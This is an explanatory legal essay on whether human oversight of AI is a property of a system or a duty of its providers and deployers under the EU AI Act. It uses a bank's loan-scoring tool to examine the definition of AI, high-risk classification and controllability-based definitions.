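# Is human oversight a property of an AI system or a duty of those who build and operate it?

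## Three things called human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union regulates it through the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a small number of uses and places few requirements on most others. Its strictest rules for permitted systems, including human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning those whose use or product type could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights.

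Suppose a bank uses software trained on past loans to assess applications for personal loans. The software uses an applicant's income and payment history to calculate a score and recommend that the bank lend or refuse. A loan officer must look at the result and press "confirm" before the bank sends the applicant a decision. If asked about the AI Act, the bank could reply that the tool is not AI in the legal sense, because a person makes every decision. It could also reply that it already meets its oversight duty, because a person confirms every result.

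Both replies rely on the same officer, but they make different claims. If "the tool is not AI" is right, the Act does not cover the tool, and the bank has no duties under it for this software, including oversight, logs and notice to applicants. A bank that says "we already meet the duty" assumes that the Act does cover the tool, and claims to meet only the oversight requirement. Even if its oversight is perfect, it must still meet the Act's other requirements.

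A lawyer could argue both in the alternative, but would need different evidence for each. Whether the tool is AI depends on how the software works, while the bank's compliance with its duty depends on what the officer understands, how much time there is for each file, and whether the bank lets its staff overrule the score.

A scope condition is a fact that must hold before a rule applies. Being a motor vehicle is a scope condition of most traffic law, while wearing a seat belt is a requirement of it. The bank's claim that its tool is not AI is roughly like claiming that a car is no longer a motor vehicle once the driver wears a seat belt, although we would have to check the legal definition to be sure.

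### A property, an activity and an obligation

The question is hard to answer partly because people use "human oversight" for three things. Controllability is a property of a system, the extent to which people can understand, steer, override or stop it. Oversight proper is the activity of people monitoring the system and intervening when they need to. The oversight duty is a legal obligation to make that activity possible or to assign people to do it.

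Engineers already treat the property separately from the other things called human oversight. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines controllability as "the property of an AI system which allows a controller to intervene" in its functioning. The system must be able to show the controller its current state, and it must be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. In the loan tool, the score and reasons on the officer's screen help meet the first condition, and the "confirm" and "reject" buttons help meet the second. A tool that showed only "refuse", without a score or reasons, would do badly on the first condition even if it had both buttons.

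In this definition, ISO/IEC deliberately leave open who or what the controller is. It can be any authorised external agent, including another piece of software. A separate entry defines the verb "control" as the activity of comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting it when the two differ. The specification describes the property, controllability, as "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", which means it is necessary for oversight but may be far from sufficient.

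The three are easy to distinguish. Suppose two loan officers use the same software. One opens the file, compares the score with the payslips and occasionally overturns it. The other presses "confirm" four hundred times a day. The software is equally controllable for both, and the bank's legal duty is the same, but only the first officer is overseeing anything. If the software showed no reasons and took no corrections, the careful officer would be just as diligent but would have very little to work with. If the bank assigned nobody to oversee the software, any legal duty to do so would still apply, and the bank would be in breach of it.

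The officer who confirms everything may be showing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of this tendency in themselves.

Two more terms describe the person's role in the process. A human in the loop, like the bank's officer, must contribute before the process can produce a decision. A human on the loop can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the bank let the tool approve small loans by itself while a supervisor watched a dashboard and could halt it, the supervisor would be on the loop. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists in healthcare, makes nearly the same distinction under other names. Under "direct control", the AI performs a task and then waits for the user to act. Under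 "supervisory control", it senses, decides and acts by itself, but the user can still intervene. Under "no control", nobody can intervene in time, and the chapter calls such devices autonomous. The chapter classes all of these as types of controllability, so they describe how a device works, not whether the person overseeing it is paying attention.

"Autonomous" has several meanings in this field, and one of them makes the bank's case look better than it is. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The loan tool cannot switch itself to insurance pricing, so by this definition it is not autonomous but "heteronomous", the standard's word for a system that operates under external constraint. The AI Act's drafters used "autonomy"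 in a much weaker sense, to mean some degree of independence from human involvement. If the Act used the ISO meaning, hardly any product on the market would count as AI.

The ISO standard does not support that conclusion. ISO/IEC define an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, and a note adds that such systems have varying levels of automation. The definition does not depend on whether anyone is supervising the system, and a heteronomous AI system is ordinary in this vocabulary. These standards are voluntary and do not bind courts, and judges will read the Act's own words. But the definition suggests that lawyers did not simply invent the distinction between a system's nature and the supervision around it.

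### The order of questions in the AI Act

Anyone applying the AI Act's high-risk rules has to answer four questions in order, because a "no" to either of the first two ends the inquiry into the oversight duty.

| Question | Where the answer lies | What settles it | The bank's loan tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Article 3(1) | How the system is designed and works | Very probably, as a model that learned from past loans |
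| Is it high-risk? | Article 6, with Annexes I and III | What the system is for | Yes, it scores the creditworthiness of individuals |
| What must the system be like? | Chapter III, Section 2, including Article 14 | The Act's requirements, scaled for oversight to risk, autonomy and context | People must be able to oversee it effectively |
| Who owes what? | Chapter III, Section 3, including Article 26 | Each party's role | The maker builds for oversight, the bank assigns people to it |

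The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also begin with the definition of an AI system. A system must meet that definition before it can be classed as high-risk, and some automated decision tools do not.

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Point 5(b) of that list covers evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies.

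According to the European Commission, the loan officer's involvement does not affect whether the bank's tool is high-risk. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Annex III, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The Commission treats oversight as something the law requires of a system once it is high-risk. One of its examples is a score of a person's creditworthiness meant to *support* a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, which is much like the bank's tool and already assumes a human decision-maker. Another is a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, which is high-risk although the case handler makes the final decision. Point 5(b) covers only natural persons, so the bank's tool would fall outside it if it scored only companies.

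A provider may, however, exempt a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. What people do around the system can help show that its task is that limited, but the European Commission adds that a provider cannot qualify simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. The exemption is never available for profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics from personal data. A credit score computed from someone's income and payment history is clearly profiling, so the loan tool stays high-risk.

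The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft for comment on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the draft seems well supported on this point, because Annex III lists uses, and a loan assessment is the same use whether or not someone confirms it.

Human control becomes relevant under the Act only after a system has been found to be both AI and high-risk. Article 14 then requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A tool that waits for an officer to approve a loan may therefore need a different amount or kind of oversight from one that approves loans by itself.

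The remaining question is who owes the duty. Suppose the bank bought its tool from a software firm. The firm is then the provider, which Article 3 defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer, defined as whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the bank had built the tool for its own use under its own name, it would be both. It can also take on a provider's obligations later, for example by putting its own brand on the firm's high-risk product or substantially modifying it. In everyday speech the bank "operates" the tool, but the Act's term "operator" also covers importers, distributors and others, so "deployer" is safer.

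The loan officer carries out the oversight but is neither provider nor deployer. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the officer is undertrained or overworked, that is primarily the bank's failure under the Act.

### When the rules apply

The four questions did not all become live on the same day. The EU amended the timetable in July 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates now stand as follows:

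- 2 February 2025: the definition of an AI system, along with the rest of the Act's general provisions and most of its prohibitions.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules, oversight included, for the uses listed in Annex III. This is the date for the loan tool.
- 2 August 2028: the same rules for products and safety components under Annex I.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Legislators postponed them because the technical standards that providers need were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Legislators did not change the definition of an AI system.

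So the bank's claim to have met its oversight duty under the Act is about a year early, because as of December 2026 that duty does not yet apply. The bank's claim that the tool is not AI already matters, because if the tool is an AI system, the Act's prohibitions and Article 4 apply now. Article 4 requires the bank to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with the tool.

The amendment has another effect that might help the bank more than either of its arguments. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market or in service before they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private bank's loan tool already running on 1 December 2027 could stay outside the oversight duty until its design changes significantly.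 The software firm could also keep selling the same model unchanged, because the rules look to the date when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. It is uncertain how long this would last in practice. Lenders rebuild their scoring models as borrowers and the economy change, and a thorough rebuild would probably count as a significant design change. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on newer data would count.

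## Does human control take a system outside the legal definition of AI?

The bank's claim that its loan tool is not AI depends on Article 3(1) of the AI Act. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may keep learning after its release but does not have to.

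The bank would rely on the word "autonomy". Article 3(1) alone does not settle the matter, because it does not specify how much autonomy is enough.

Recital 12 comes closer to answering the question. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. According to Recital 12, AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. A system can meet this description even if people are involved, as long as it can do something without them. The bank would reply that its tool does nothing without people, since no applicant hears anything until the officer clicks. Whether that is right depends on which we count as the tool's action, calculating the score or granting the loan.

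### What the Commission wrote about autonomy

The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish guidance on the definition of an AI system. The Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) at the start of 2025 and finalized them on 29 July. Like the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, they do not bind the Court of Justice, but companies and regulators have little other guidance until the Court rules.

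In paragraphs 14 to 21, which cover autonomy, the European Commission describes a scale of interaction between people and machines, from systems in which people perform every task through manually operated functions to systems that need no human involvement. A system meets the autonomy condition if its makers designed it to work with "some reasonable degree of independence of actions". Recital 12's account of autonomy does not include the word "reasonable", and the Commission does not explain in the guidelines what the word adds.

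The lower end of the scale is the one that matters for the bank, and paragraph 17 describes it in two sentences that are hard to reconcile. The first excludes systems "designed to operate solely with full manual human involvement and intervention", which on its own seems to remove only tools that do nothing except what a person makes them do by hand. But according to the second, human involvement and intervention can be direct, for example through manual controls, or indirect, through "automated systems-based controls which allow humans to delegate or supervise system operations".

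If supervision counts as human involvement, and a system that runs solely with human involvement is not AI, then perhaps a system that runs only under supervision is not AI. The bank's tool never produces a decision without an officer, so the bank could cite paragraph 17 in its defence.

### Two readings of paragraph 17

On a wide reading, this exclusion removes any system under constant human supervision from the definition, and so from the Act. On a narrow reading, it removes only manually operated tools, meaning tools for which a person specifies every output. The Act covers the loan tool only on the narrow reading.

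Lawyers have done little to settle this. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (April 2025), repeats the exclusion and the remark about indirect controls but does not resolve the tension between them.

Paragraph 17 excludes systems that run *solely* with *full manual* involvement, not every system that always has a person involved. The wide reading works only if we skip the italicized words. Delegating a task to software involves a person, but it is nearly the opposite of doing the task by hand. A supervisor who watches a dashboard is also involved, without operating anything.

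The narrow reading also has a problem, because an exclusion that covers only manual tools would not need to mention delegating or supervising. Perhaps the drafters had in mind machinery that passes a person's commands through an automated controller. A crane operator moves a joystick, the controller converts the movement into motor currents, and the crane goes exactly where the operator sends it. That control is indirect but still manual in the relevant sense. But "delegate or supervise" would be an odd way to describe using a joystick. The wording may simply be bad drafting, with a general remark about human involvement placed directly after an exclusion that it now seems to widen.

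Paragraph 18 of the European Commission's guidelines considers a system that needs manually provided inputs but then generates an output by itself. Such a system has enough independence because no person has "manually controlled, or explicitly and exactly specified" the output. The loan tool is similar, since the officer may type in an applicant's income and payment history but does not choose the score.

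The other example in paragraph 18 is stronger evidence against the wide reading. It is "an expert system following a delegation of process automation by humans", which takes input from a person and produces something like a recommendation. (An expert system draws conclusions from knowledge that human experts have encoded.) The European Commission treats this system as independent enough to meet the definition, even though delegation is one of the two forms of indirect involvement in paragraph 17. Delegation therefore does not by itself take a system outside the definition. Paragraph 17 mentions supervision alongside delegation, and nothing in it indicates that the two have different effects.

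Paragraphs 53 to 58, which explain the four kinds of output, deal with supervision more directly. In paragraph 57, the European Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that recommends a candidate to hire, and people then evaluate the recommendation. If the employer applied it automatically, it would become a decision. Human review therefore affects whether the output counts as a recommendation or a decision, but Article 3(1) lists both, so the system can be AI in either case. Ordinary software can also make recommendations, but it falls outside the definition because of how it works, not because people check its output.

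According to paragraph 54, predictions require the least human involvement of the four outputs, yet paragraph 58 describes decisions as involving no human intervention at all. Paragraph 54 is probably about how much human work it takes to produce a prediction, and paragraph 58 about whether anyone intervenes before a decision takes effect. The apparent conflict does not help the bank, because the definition includes all four outputs, however much human involvement each has.

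### Why the narrow reading is better

Guidelines cannot change the Act, so the narrow reading needs support in the Act's own text. The simplest support is the word "recommendations" in Article 3(1). A recommendation is advice to somebody who will decide, so legislators would have had little reason to include the word if a final human decision took a system out of the definition. Annex III also supports the narrow reading. Its eighth area includes systems intended to assist judges in researching facts and law and in applying the law to a case. The Act classes these systems as high-risk AI even though the judge still gives the judgment.

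The words "designed to" also direct attention to what the makers built the system to be capable of, whatever a particular customer does with it. Suppose the software firm sells the same tool to two banks. One has an officer confirm each result, and the other lets the tool send out decisions overnight. If staffing settled the question, the same software would be AI at only one of the banks, and its status could change whenever a bank reorganised its loans department. The firm couldn't know in advance whether its tool would count as AI, yet a provider must meet the high-risk requirements before placing a system on the market, as the European Commission points out in its 2026 draft. In its guidelines on the definition, the Commission likewise wants the assessment to rest on "the specific architecture and functionality of a given system", which does not include how a bank staffs its loans department.

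The bank can fairly reply that human control is part of the design if the firm builds the confirmation step into the software, so that nothing can leave the bank without a click. The contrast between design and use is therefore not enough to support the argument. But the click controls what happens to the score after the tool has produced it. The tool can still produce the score without anyone specifying it, which is the capability that paragraph 18 describes.

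"Varying levels of autonomy" also presupposes that some AI systems have low levels. A critic could object that the phrase is too vague to support that inference. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* makes a similar complaint: because Article 3(1) requires only "varying levels" of autonomy and adds that a system "may" adapt, it is unclear how much of either the definition demands. Read alone, the phrase might even cover systems with no autonomy, but Recital 12 requires some degree of independence, though not a high one.

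The AI Act's definition closely follows one by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. When the OECD revised its definition in 2023, it dropped the words "designed to operate with varying levels", because a reader might take them to describe a single system whose autonomy changes over time. It wrote instead that different AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy". The EU kept the older wording. If that wording is read in the sense the OECD wanted to avoid, the bank could also argue that a tool that always waits for an officer falls outside the definition, because its level of autonomy never varies. But Recital 12 describes a minimum level of autonomy that each system must reach, and doesn't require that level to vary.

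The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that autonomy in the revised definition means "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated autonomy to it and automated a process. Autonomy in this sense begins with delegation, so it is hard to see how delegation could also remove it. The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum on the definition adds that human supervision can occur at any stage of an AI system's life, from design and data collection to operation and monitoring, and so treats supervised AI systems as ordinary. The OECD also deliberately keeps responsibility for harm out of the definition and leaves each country to decide which AI systems to regulate and how.

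The agreement between the OECD and the EU deserves some weight, but less than two independent opinions would. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and the academic literature. They found that most official definitions descend from the OECD's, and that the OECD's successive changes had made its ambiguities worse. They focused mainly on the boundary between a model and the system around it, but the concept of autonomy seems to have had a similar history.

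The strongest argument against the wide reading comes from Article 14, which requires human oversight. If the software firm builds in everything the article requires and the bank staffs the oversight perfectly, the tool might no longer count as an AI system on the wide reading. Article 14 would then stop applying, and the firm could remove the oversight. But removing it would make the tool an AI system again, and the firm would have to put the oversight back. It would be strange for a law to release people from a duty as soon as they had fulfilled it.

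A defender of the wide reading could say that only *complete* supervision takes a system outside the definition, so Article 14 would still govern systems under partial supervision. That avoids the circle in most cases, but the result is still perverse, because a firm could escape six of the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15 by thoroughly meeting the seventh, oversight. The other six cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logs, information for deployers, and accuracy and security. Oversight does not replace them, because it does not catch the same faults. For example, a loan officer who carefully checks every file cannot tell from the files that the firm trained its model on data in which young borrowers hardly appear.

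The wide reading would also weaken the Act's prohibitions, which likewise apply only to AI systems. One of them bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personality and treats them badly in ways that are unjustified or unrelated to the original behaviour. On the wide reading, the Act would allow an authority to run such a system as long as a clerk approved each score. It is hard to believe that legislators meant this.

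### The best case for the wide reading

A good lawyer for the bank would start from Recital 12 rather than paragraph 17. The recital refers to independence of *actions*, and a tool that only displays a number on a screen, and cannot send a letter or move money, has arguably not acted.

The lawyer could also argue that the narrow reading makes the autonomy condition redundant. Courts usually assume that each part of a definition has some effect. On the narrow reading, the autonomy condition excludes only tools whose outputs people specify completely. But such tools do not infer anything, so the inference condition already excludes them. The wide reading gives the autonomy condition an effect of its own. It also fits a plausible purpose, because the European Commission associates additional risks with systems that can operate with little or no human intervention.

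This case is better than the one from paragraph 17, and its point about redundancy is largely correct, but its argument about actions is weaker. Article 3(1) lists predictions and recommendations as outputs of an AI system. If a system acted only when it changed something in the outside world by itself, systems that just predict or recommend would never act. The "actions" in the recital must therefore include producing an output for somebody else to use.

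As for redundancy, the word "autonomy" is useful, but mostly outside the definition. Under Article 14, the amount of oversight depends partly on a system's level of autonomy, and in paragraph 21 the European Commission tells providers to consider that level when they devise oversight measures. This advice makes sense only if systems with different levels of autonomy all remain AI systems. The redundancy seems to have arisen from how the EU adapted the OECD's definition, which mentions autonomy in a separate sentence, as a remark about how AI systems differ from each other. The EU moved that remark into the main sentence, where it looks like a test.

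Paragraph 21 does not support the wide reading on risk either, because the risks that come with greater autonomy are additional to those a closely supervised system already has. Being classed as AI also has few legal consequences, which should ease any worry that the narrow reading covers too much software. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, which is broadly right, although it overlooks the modest duty on AI literacy in Article 4.

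The narrow reading leaves some hard cases. A surgical robot that copies the movements of a surgeon's hand is a manual tool, however sophisticated. If its software has learned to filter out tremor, the surgeon specifies most of each movement and the software infers the rest. It is unclear whether that is enough independence, and the phrase "some reasonable degree" does little to settle it. The bank's tool is far from this boundary, because the officer specifies no part of the score.

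### Why inference does the sorting

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) argue in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* that the autonomy condition cannot separate AI from other software if it is so easy to meet. They say that what the Act calls autonomy is closer to automation, which ordinary software also achieves. They note that the legal scholar Philipp Hacker had already singled out inference as the decisive feature, because conventional programs may satisfy the rest of the definition.

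Payroll software, for example, can calculate and pay thousands of salaries overnight with no one involved. It is much more independent of people than the loan tool, which waits for an officer every time. But if people wrote all its rules, it is not an AI system, because Recital 12 excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules "defined solely by natural persons".

Computer scientists often use "autonomy" differently. As Poretschkin and Naeven explain, an agent in this sense is autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it perceives and learns instead of on knowledge its designer supplied. This is close to what the Act means by inference. They show that paragraph 18 of the guidelines, which requires that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified" the output, could fit either concept. If software running on human-written rules fails this requirement, autonomy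 is nearly the same as inference. If the requirement means only that nobody controls the output by hand, autonomy is automation, which payroll software also has.

Poretschkin and Naeven's analysis weakens the bank's case, although they were not writing about supervised systems. The loan tool learned its scoring from past loans, so nobody wrote down the score it should give each applicant. It also calculates the score without human involvement. The officer's confirmation changes neither fact, so the tool has autonomy in both senses.

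The European Commission calls the capability to infer a "key, indispensable condition". Following Recital 12, it recognises two families of techniques that provide this capability. Machine learning derives a model from data. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded, as expert systems for medical diagnosis did. The second family is harder to separate from ordinary software, because an expert system also runs on knowledge that people wrote down. It is supposed to reason from this knowledge to new conclusions, whereas payroll software only executes instructions.

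The guidelines also divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and the European Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring in particular to the building phase. The seven elements of the definition do not all have to be present in both phases. For the loan tool, much of the relevant inference took place when the software firm trained the model, months before any officer saw a score, so nothing the officer does later can undo it.

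The bank would therefore do better to argue that its tool does not infer, an argument that does not depend on the loan officer's involvement. Some lenders can argue this because many credit scorecards use simple statistical methods whose status under the Act is disputed.

A case now before the Court of Justice might clarify some of this. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the dispute is between two Bulgarian insurers, and the evidence includes a report that an expert produced with the help of software. The software automatically simulates a road accident from data that the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The expert then checked its calculations against professional knowledge. As with the loan tool, a person supplies the inputs, the software produces the output, and a person checks the result. The Sofia District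 Court has asked whether such software is a high-risk AI system, and whether the expert's check is enough for a court to rely on the report.

Under paragraph 18, the software would have enough autonomy, whatever the expert did afterwards. But the Court may never decide that issue. None of the ten questions cites Article 3(1). EU Law Radar observes that the relevant entry in Annex III covers systems for judicial authorities, and an expert is not one on a literal reading. The Court could also find that the program does not infer, if it merely applies equations of motion that people wrote. The European Commission would exclude even some physics simulations that machine learning speeds up. The Bulgarian court has also had to ask whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply. An earlier reference from the same court, Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24,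 YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), concerned automatically generated phone bills and also contained no question about the definition.

### Five versions of the loan tool

The table below shows the difference between control and inference by varying them one at a time. It lists five versions of the bank's tool, in order of how much the software does without the officer, and assumes that every version except the calculator uses a model that infers.

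| Version | What the software does | What the officer does | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Works out the monthly repayment | Enters the figures and decides | No |
| Score on request | Predicts the risk of default | Asks for a score and decides | Yes |
| Recommendation to approve | Recommends lending or refusing | Confirms or rejects each result | Yes |
| Veto window | Decides, then waits a day before telling the applicant | Can stop the decision during that day | Yes |
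| Automatic decision | Decides and tells the applicant at once | Nothing in the individual case | Yes |

For a loan of P at a monthly interest rate r over n months, the calculator computes the monthly repayment as P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). If an applicant borrows €10,000 for three years at 0.5% a month, the repayment is about €304 a month. People chose the formula, and the software learned nothing from past borrowers. The European Commission calls this kind of program basic data processing and puts ordinary spreadsheets in the same category.

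The officer is just as much in charge when the software gives a score on request. The officer opens the file, enters the data, asks for the score and may ignore it. But the software now predicts something nobody has specified, using patterns it found in earlier loans. It is an AI system for the reason given in paragraph 18.

The bank's present tool goes a step further and recommends approval. The officer evaluates that recommendation, as a person does in the recruitment example.

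The veto window moves the officer onto the loop. If the officer does nothing for a day, the applicant receives the software's decision. It is unclear whether to call the output a "decision", because paragraph 58 reserves that word for processes without any human intervention. A result that the officer lets through looks like a decision, while one that the officer stops looks more like a rejected recommendation. The label doesn't affect the tool's status, since Article 3(1) includes both words.

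Most people would readily call the automatic decision AI, and they would be right, but that has little to do with its being automatic. Suppose the bank gave the calculator one more rule, to refuse anyone whose repayment would exceed a third of their income, and let it send out the refusals overnight without an officer seeing them. The process would be fully automatic, but the calculator would still very probably not be an AI system, because people would have written both the formula and the rule.

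In the table, legal status changes only between the calculator and the score on request. The officer has the same control in both cases, but the software in the second case infers. To take the tool outside the definition, the bank would have to replace the model with software that does not infer. Assigning a second officer to check the first would improve oversight, perhaps considerably, but the tool would still be an AI system.

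## Should lack of control define AI instead?

A loan officer's click does not stop the bank's tool from being AI under the Act, because the definition depends on how the software infers. In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" remains vague when applied to real software. They propose "limited controllability" as a more workable indicator of an AI system. If they are right, the bank's argument about control is sensible, but the Act's current definition does not support it.

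### Why "infer" causes trouble

Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The software multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A computer finds the weights that best fit past cases. Lenders have used the method for decades, and it is still unclear whether it counts as AI under the Act.

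In paragraph 42 of its guidelines on the definition, the European Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". It says these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that this is confusing, because under Recital 12 the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing.

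According to *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a comment by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the law covers regression except in the context of optimisation. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, likewise thinks the exclusion probably concerns software that speeds up regression calculations, not regression itself. A lender who wants regression excluded can cite another sentence in paragraph 42, which treats many years of established use as a sign of basic data processing.

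Earlier drafts of the Act were clearer about whether statistical methods count as AI. The original proposal listed AI methods in an annex, including general statistical ones, and critics objected that the list would cover a lot of conventional software. A compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the annex but named logistic regression in a recital as a machine learning technique. The final text does not mention regression.

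Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that the boundary is also unclear for expert systems and other knowledge-based software, because the guidelines exclude some similar programs.

### The case for a control test

Meinel and colleagues use COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as an example of technically simple software that can produce high-risk outcomes. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes the tool's scale for pretrial release as "a weighted linear combination of risk factors", such as employment status, history of drug abuse and length of time in the community. Anyone with the weights could calculate the final score by hand, but the score may influence whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If regression falls outside the Act's definition of AI,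 a European tool built the same way would not be subject to the Act's high-risk rules, however much harm it did.

Software written entirely by hand is an even clearer gap. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) interprets the Act as excluding traditional rule-based systems, even complex ones whose use carries high risks. It also reports that one scholar disagrees and would include complex rule-based systems because they can share typical problems of AI, such as a lack of transparency. For example, a welfare office's staff might spend twenty years writing 10,000 rules for calculating benefits. The program would have learned nothing from data, but nobody could predict what it would do with an unusual family. A test of controllability could cover this program, which the inference test excludes.

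Meinel and colleagues also warn of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms design their products to fall under lighter rules. They see a particular danger in rule-based systems that include the results of statistical or machine learning methods. For example, the bank's software firm could train a model on past loans, read off the points it gives for each answer, and have an employee type them into a spreadsheet as fixed rules. The spreadsheet would not learn, but it would give every applicant the same score as the model. It should not qualify for the exclusion in Recital 12, which covers only rules that people alone defined, because a computer helped to define these. But a regulator who saw only the spreadsheet might never find out where the numbers came from.

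When other laws have defined their scope by technique, some companies have avoided them by switching to a different technique. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the example of seed producers who responded to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to produce mutations. The rules did not cover the resulting crops, although their qualities were similar to those of genetically modified ones. A definition based on what people can control would be harder to avoid in this way.

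### Whose control, and over what?

A legal test based on "limited controllability" has to specify whose control counts, because the phrase could mean several things. With COMPAS, a judge can ignore the score but cannot change the weights behind it. The company that makes COMPAS can change the weights but does not decide what happens to the defendant, who controls neither the weights nor the decision. Engineers, by contrast, can leave the controller unspecified, as ISO/IEC do in their definition of controllability.

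The definition could instead refer to a lack of control by the people who use the system. This seems to track risk well, because a tool that staff can stop is usually less dangerous than one they can't. But it is circular in the same way as the wide reading of paragraph 17, since a provider could escape the Act's scope by complying with Article 14. The wide reading depends on a badly drafted guideline that courts can ignore, whereas here legislators would have written the problem into the definition.

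Firms would have a financial reason to avoid the Act this way. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. They study "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. One of their examples is a "human veneer", human involvement that a firm adds so it can argue that its system is not autonomous. They think the current definition may already allow this for tools that only give advice. The Commission's treatment of autonomy makes that argument weak today, but it would be a good argument if the definition depended on how much control users have. The veneer might not make anyone safer, because of automation bias.

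Control by users also varies from one customer to another, so the same tool could again be AI at one bank and not at the next. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that AI systems should be defined by features that do not change. An octopus can change its colour and shape, but it always has three hearts and eight limbs, so a good definition would mention the hearts and limbs. They are mainly worried about technology that changes over time, but their argument applies at least as well to user control, which a bank can change by rewriting its staff manual.

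A defender of the proposal could reply that the Act's definition already includes a feature that depends on people, namely autonomy. Villalobos-Quesada argues that autonomy is not an intrinsic property of a technology, because it depends on how people divide tasks and control between themselves and the system. That seems right, so dependence on people cannot by itself disqualify a criterion. But the Act's definition refers to the level of autonomy the makers *designed* the system to have, and almost all software has enough to qualify. Differences between customers therefore rarely affect whether a product is AI. They would affect this all the time if the definition depended mainly on user control.

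### Control over how outputs are generated

The better reply is that the test should concern control over how the system generates its outputs, not supervision of the system in use. The test would be whether the developers can decide, or at least work out in advance, what the software will produce from a given input. The loan officer's review would be irrelevant to this test, because the officer can reject a score but has no say in how the tool calculates it.

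This definition avoids most of the circularity, because stop buttons, dashboards and trained staff deal with a system's outputs without changing how it produces them. A little circularity remains. If a firm replaced a neural network with a short table of points so that loan officers could understand the scores, it would also gain control over how the tool generates them, and the tool might then fall outside the Act because the firm had made oversight easier. We might accept this for a tool that really is simpler, but the table could still come from data that includes very few young borrowers, and the firm would no longer have to meet the Act's requirements on training data.

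The reply also covers most of the variation between customers, since two banks running the same software get the same scores from the same files. The exception is a product that lets each bank retrain the model or set its own weights.

This version of the test is very close to the one the Act already has. Recital 12 excludes software that follows only rules defined by people, and the Commission asks whether a person has "explicitly and exactly specified" the output. When developers can't say in advance what a system will produce, it is usually because data shaped its rules, which means the system infers. The two tests differ mainly for software that is complicated but written by hand, and for software that learned from data but is easy to understand.

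| Software | Did data shape its rules? | Can its developers foresee and change its outputs? | Which test would make it AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment calculator | No | Yes | Neither |
| Benefits program with 10,000 hand-written rules | No | Only partly | Control |
| Table of points fitted to past loans | Yes, at least the points | Yes | Inference, if fitting the points is enough |
| Neural network trained on past loans | Yes | Only partly | Both |

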